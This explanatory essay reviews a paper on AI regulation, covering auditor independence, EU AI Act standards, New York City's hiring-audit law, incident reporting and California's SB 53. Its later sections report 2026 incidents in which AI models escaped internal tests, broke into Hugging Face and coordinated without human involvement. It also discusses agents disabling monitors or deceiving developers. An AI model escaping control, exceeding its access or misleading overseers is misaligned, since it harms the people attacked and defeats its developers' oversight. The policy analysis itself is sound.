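In a first-party audit, a company's own staff check its system, ideally in a team separate from the people who built it. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as a bank might before buying software. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the company checks the system. In financial auditing, independence usually means receiving nothing from the company except the audit fee. A stricter definition, which a government inspector would meet, would rule out the fee as well.

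Auditors need something definite to check. Financial auditing has one set of rules for how companies report their figures and another for how auditors verify them. A law that only requires AI to be fair leaves each auditor to decide how to measure fairness. But if the law names a single measure, a system can pass while being biased in a way the measure misses. Experience in Belgium still favours definite rules, since rules-based auditing there reduced errors and made financial auditors more independent.

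Auditors can apply the same rules differently. Daniel Ho, one of the paper's authors, found in earlier research that health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. More training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. AI auditors would need at least as much training, since their profession is much younger.

Governments hope that standards organisations will supply the missing rules. At these organisations, technical experts from many companies spend years negotiating common specifications. American researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986. The government did not collect ten fingerprints at all its visa offices and airports until 2008. Sending one engineer to standards meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, which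 favours large firms. AI may also change so quickly that a standard is out of date soon after the experts agree on it.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act depends on this process. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a standard the European Commission has requested and accepted, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one, which European Parliament Research gives as August 2025 and a presentation from the Council of the EU gives as August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates.

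To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip the final vote if its consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would be held for the next version. The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect from 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers quality management, meaning how a company governs, documents and controls its AI work. This is probably easier to agree on than a measure of whether a system is fair. Other drafts are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation only in May 2026, as did a cybersecurity standard that iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists for publication in January 2027.

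The EU has therefore had to postpone parts of the law. Late standards were one reason compliance proved harder than expected, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) approved that amendment in June. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028.

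Guha and colleagues were right to expect delay, but less accurate in describing the Act as requiring third parties to assess high-risk systems. For most of the sensitive uses it lists, including hiring, the Act lets providers assess themselves. The standards therefore matter more, because no outside auditor will notice if a provider interprets a vague duty in its own favor.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it pointed companies to a code of practice that does not give them the same presumption of compliance. There are also doubts about how openly the standards bodies work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in November.

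### Who pays the auditor?

A good standard achieves little if auditors have a reason to report that everyone meets it. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants in this group went on to pollute less.

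Guha and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that auditors are more truthful when the company does not pay them. But the trial changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of how auditors were paid from their fear of a second inspection. A legislator who wanted the same result would be wise to copy all the changes. That may be difficult with AI, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a hiring algorithm is fair, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney again.

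Two early audits of hiring software show how much a company can control when it sets the terms. HireVue, a large vendor, announced that its software had passed a civil rights audit by the firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. HireVue appears to have kept the audit's scope narrow, and it required readers of the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, promoted its audit as the work of a neutral third party but framed the questions the auditors asked. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. Both audits were voluntary, so a law could do better by giving auditors a right of access and requiring companies to publish the results.

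Government inspectors would avoid the conflict of interest, but there are too few of them. At the time of the paper, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, lacked the capacity for a full AI auditing programme. Congress had also once let the agency's funding lapse after a dispute over its powers.

"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" suggests a compromise in which private firms audit AI systems and a public body inspects their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is such a body for audits of company accounts. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Accounting firms that audit public companies must register with it and follow its auditing standards, and its inspectors re-examine some of their audits. In 2022 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed over 800 audits, and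 it expected to report deficiencies in 40% of them.

The board concentrates on audits it considers risky, so 40% is not the failure rate for the whole profession. A deficiency also usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence, and the accounts may still have been correct. Some critics take the figure as proof that the board is too lenient, while accounting firms complain that the board punishes technicalities. Studies have found that the board's inspections improve audits in the United States and abroad. But if so many inspected financial audits still fall short after decades of common standards, AI auditors will need close supervision for a long time.

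### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require companies to publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under the city's Local Law 144, employers that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Pymetrics had lobbied for the law with the help of a political strategy firm.

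The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice while it dealt with questions about what an audit had to contain. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published draft rules and revised them after each of two public hearings. CIO Dive reported that enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

The city's final rule for Local Law 144 makes the auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it sets no ratio that a tool must reach. Guha and colleagues are therefore wrong, or at least misleading, when they write that the law relies on the 80% rule to determine whether a tool is discriminatory, although impact ratios compare selection rates in much the same way. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the employer's duties as getting the audit,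 publishing the summary and giving the notices. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 could comply by publishing that number and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might cite the figure in a discrimination case under other laws. This makes Local Law 144 closer to a disclosure law that uses auditors to produce the information.

Few employers have disclosed anything. For *Null Compliance*, students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website looking for audits and notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city's jurisdiction, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors tried to collect every audit that employers had published by early November 2024 and found 116.

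The other employers may not all have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law defines them narrowly. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that employers fall outside the law if human managers play the predominant role, which an outsider cannot easily check. Most of the published audits showed tools meeting the 80% threshold, but these may not be typical, because an employer with bad results has an incentive to decide that its tool is exempt.

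The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement up to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Its staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The shortage of technical experts in government, which Guha and colleagues emphasise, was only part of the trouble. The department had also not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

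The department has since agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former FTC official who has more money and staff. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so more employers may publish their audit results. Tougher enforcement would not affect employers that leave the main decision to a manager. State lawmakers have proposed bills to close that gap and to let applicants sue the developers and vendors of hiring tools as well as the employers that use them.

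## What did the authors recommend, and how was the paper received?

Guha and colleagues mainly recommend collecting reports of harm. New York City also relied on people reporting problems to enforce its hiring law, with poor results, but under this proposal companies would have to make many of the reports themselves. The authors also recommend putting private auditors under public supervision, using existing agencies rather than creating a new one, and no longer treating disputes over values as technical details. None of this requires officials to approve a model before its release.

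### Collecting reports of harm

Developers usually learn about their models' faults before officials do. Guha and colleagues warn in their brief that without good information about harms, regulation is almost certain to miss its target. Under adverse event reporting, companies must tell an agency when a product harms someone or malfunctions, and users can also send in reports. The brief's examples range from a medical system's wrong diagnosis to a model that generates a biological pathogen. The agency would pass each report to a regulator with authority over the problem, or note that no regulator had that authority.

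The FDA runs such a system for medicines. A manufacturer that learns of a serious side effect missing from the drug's label must report it within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report directly. Analysts then search the database for effects that make up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. A single report proves little, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway, but a cluster gives the FDA a reason to investigate. The agency can then require a stronger warning or press the company to withdraw the drug.

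This approach suits AI because officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous, or how. Congress would also have existing systems to copy, since agencies responsible for aviation, workplace safety, consumer products and cybersecurity already collect incident reports. Guha and colleagues add that the system would need little technical or institutional capacity. That is true of receiving reports but less true of understanding them, because an analyst has to work out which model a report concerns and whether the fault lay with the model, the company that adapted it or the user. The brief also suggests light registration to help identify the model.

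Reporting works badly for harms that nobody notices. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. Discrimination by a hiring algorithm is also hard to notice, because rejected applicants cannot see how it treated everyone else and so have nothing to report. An auditor with the full results could find the pattern.

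With a rare catastrophe, though, the first report may arrive after the damage is done. Reports of near misses would help, as they do in workplace safety. Lawmakers would have to define reportable events broadly enough to include, for example, a model's failed attempt to break out of a test.

### Supervised auditors and existing agencies

Few officials could audit an AI system themselves, so Guha and colleagues recommend that private firms conduct the audits, overseen by a body like the one that supervises financial auditors. They also recommend restricting auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and paying auditors from a common fund.

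The authors oppose a new AI "superregulator" because at least eight federal agencies already have authority over some use of AI. The FDA covers medical devices, the Department of Transportation covers self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission covers hiring tools. Others cover housing, consumer finance, securities, product safety and advertising. A new agency would have to take over their powers or share them, and it would know less than they do about medicine or lending. The authors cite the Department of Homeland Security as a warning because many people, including former officials, say its creation worsened coordination between agencies. But Congress created that department by merging 22 agencies, so its history is a better argument against merging regulators than against adding one.

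The shortage of experts makes the authors more sceptical of a new agency. Under one percent of new AI PhDs enter government, so a new agency might fill its posts by taking specialists from other agencies. The article cites a Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI that listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time staff.

But the shortage is also the best argument for a central body. If the government could hire only 50 people who understood the most advanced models, eight agencies would get about six each, while a single team of 50 could test models and lend specialists to the agencies. General-purpose models also fit poorly into the way agencies now divide their work. The Department of Transportation can act on a dangerous car, but it has no reason to check whether a model still in training could escape from its developer's computers. The authors' own reporting system needs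 a central office to receive reports and pass them on. A small technical agency could do this work while other regulators kept their powers over particular uses, and most objections to a superregulator would not apply to it.

### Who decides what a vague rule means?

The authors' last recommendation concerns words such as "fair", "high risk" and "dangerous capabilities". If Congress legislates only general principles, someone else will choose between the values they contain. Companies and standards bodies may choose whatever suits the industry. Agencies have less of a conflict of interest, but the courts may reject their reading of the law. That became more likely in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

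Congress could instead settle the details itself, but then its members would have to vote openly on how much privacy to give up for better detection of bias. Guha and colleagues admit that disagreement might lead Congress to do nothing, as it has for years with comprehensive privacy legislation. They set political feasibility aside, so they don't suggest a way around this.

The authors do take a side on one of these choices, preferring an open industry, in which many outsiders can examine and modify advanced models, to one in which a few licensed companies control them. They draw on the example of cybersecurity, where OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously scans open-source software, has found more than 30,000 problems. The comparison is useful for finding faults but weaker for fixing them. A software maintainer can issue a repair for everyone to install, but an AI developer cannot recall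 a model that people have already downloaded, and those who want to misuse it will not install a safer version. The authors accept that open models may make misuse more likely and that sensitive areas may need controls.

### From the paper to California law

Little has been published in response to the paper. Anka Reuel and co-authors cite it in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda that calls for more technical work and talent in AI governance. They agree that methods and people are in short supply, but they do not test the paper's four recommendations. The paper's ideas are easier to follow through its authors' later work in California.

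In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required audits of the largest models and created a board to oversee them. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Six of the eleven people who wrote "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" took part. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the three leaders, Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer, and Daniel Ho, Percy Liang, Lindsey Gailmard and Inioluwa Deborah Raji contributed.

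The California report repeats much of the earlier advice. It recommends adverse event reporting and third-party evaluation, and it notes that existing regulators may be able to handle many of the reported problems. None of its eight principles calls for licensing. However, it is more favorable to public disclosure and accepts thresholds based on computing power or users as "imperfect but necessary". It also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

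Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credits the working group with "sound principles", which explicitly connects the report to the statute. The 2023 paper's connection to the report is an inference from shared authors and similar advice, and the working group had many other members.

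| Issue | Guha and colleagues | The California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Mandatory and voluntary | Recommended | Mandatory for a short list of severe incidents |
| Outside checks | Private audits under government oversight | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers explain how they use outside assessors |
| Public disclosure | Often unhelpful to consumers | Recommended | Safety plans, and reports on new models |
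| Size thresholds | Soon out of date | Necessary, but open to revision | 10^26 operations, with yearly advice on updating the definitions |
| Whistleblowers | Not among the four recommendations | Protected | Protection for staff who deal with severe risks |

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

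A risk is "catastrophic" under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control. The law excludes information available elsewhere in "substantially similar form". This exclusion applies the marginal risk argument that Guha and colleagues made when they compared chatbots with Wikipedia.

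Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
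- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Office of Emergency Services now runs a portal for these reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites both developers and the public to use it. The reports are confidential, and the office must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many reports it has received. The Department of Technology must advise on the law's definitions by January, and in September 2026 the scholars Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan gave the department recommendations on how to carry out the law.

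According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for safety plans and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. This slightly understates the law's force, since the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own plan. But a company can avoid the penalty by promising less, and the maximum fine for a violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

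### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under the law's definitions a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The damage was also far below the level of a catastrophe. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

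OpenAI again provided more details in August, when its staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Constantin says the company's agents had been breaking out for months before they attacked Hugging Face.

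These events support the claim that governments lack information about harms. Even in California, which had the country's first law of this kind, no rule required OpenAI to report the attack. The events also reveal a weakness in the remedy, because SB 53's list of incidents did not cover a serious attack, much as Guha and colleagues showed that a registration rule can easily miss risky models. They recommend learning from how other reporting systems define an incident, but say little about how difficult that would be for AI.

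A broader definition would not be enough, because a company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports concern that the expense could hold back competitors. Guha and colleagues warn about this kind of self-interest when companies support regulation. Such self-interest is a reason to examine the wording carefully, but not to reject monitoring, particularly if the duty covers only developers that can already afford very large training runs.

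Monitoring could also fail, because an agent able to escape from a test might be able to disable the software that monitors it or give a false account of what it had done. SB 53 covers some deception of this kind, but developers would still have to decide whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so they make the first judgement about what to report to the state.

California used other powers once the Hugging Face attack was public. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that the company's lack of safeguards led to the attack. This partly supports the authors' faith in existing authorities,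 although those authorities acted only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed what happened.

### The cost of waiting for evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that collecting evidence before imposing stricter rules can itself do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, called for more research for decades while smokers kept dying. The three researchers argue that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal, and researchers can measure familiar harms more easily than new or diffuse ones.

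This is a general argument about AI policy, not a direct reply to Guha and colleagues, and it overlaps with their advice. Casper and co-authors also want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, including incident reporting and independent risk assessments. The two groups differ on how to treat risks that nobody has yet documented. Guha and colleagues want clearer proof that a restriction would reduce harm before the government adopts it. Casper and co-authors argue that missing proof may only show that nobody has looked, or that those who looked have not published their findings.

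The California report moved some way towards that second view, saying that evidence should include modelling, simulation and experience with other technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, returned to the problem in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written with Ziosi and lead author Scott Singer. They call it an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in poor rules and acting late may leave people exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, but want the state to receive fuller information about serious incidents. The incidents of 2026 suited this gradual approach because they were mild enough to serve as warnings, but a first engineered pandemic would not be.

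Newsom now wants to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November, whose advisers included Gillian Hadfield and Reich. They include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state would set minimum safety standards, could order a dangerous model shut down, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. California also recently enacted a law that creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, which is close to what the paper proposed. The shutdown power and compulsory testing are closer to the licensing that Guha and colleagues advised against, but both are still recommendations.
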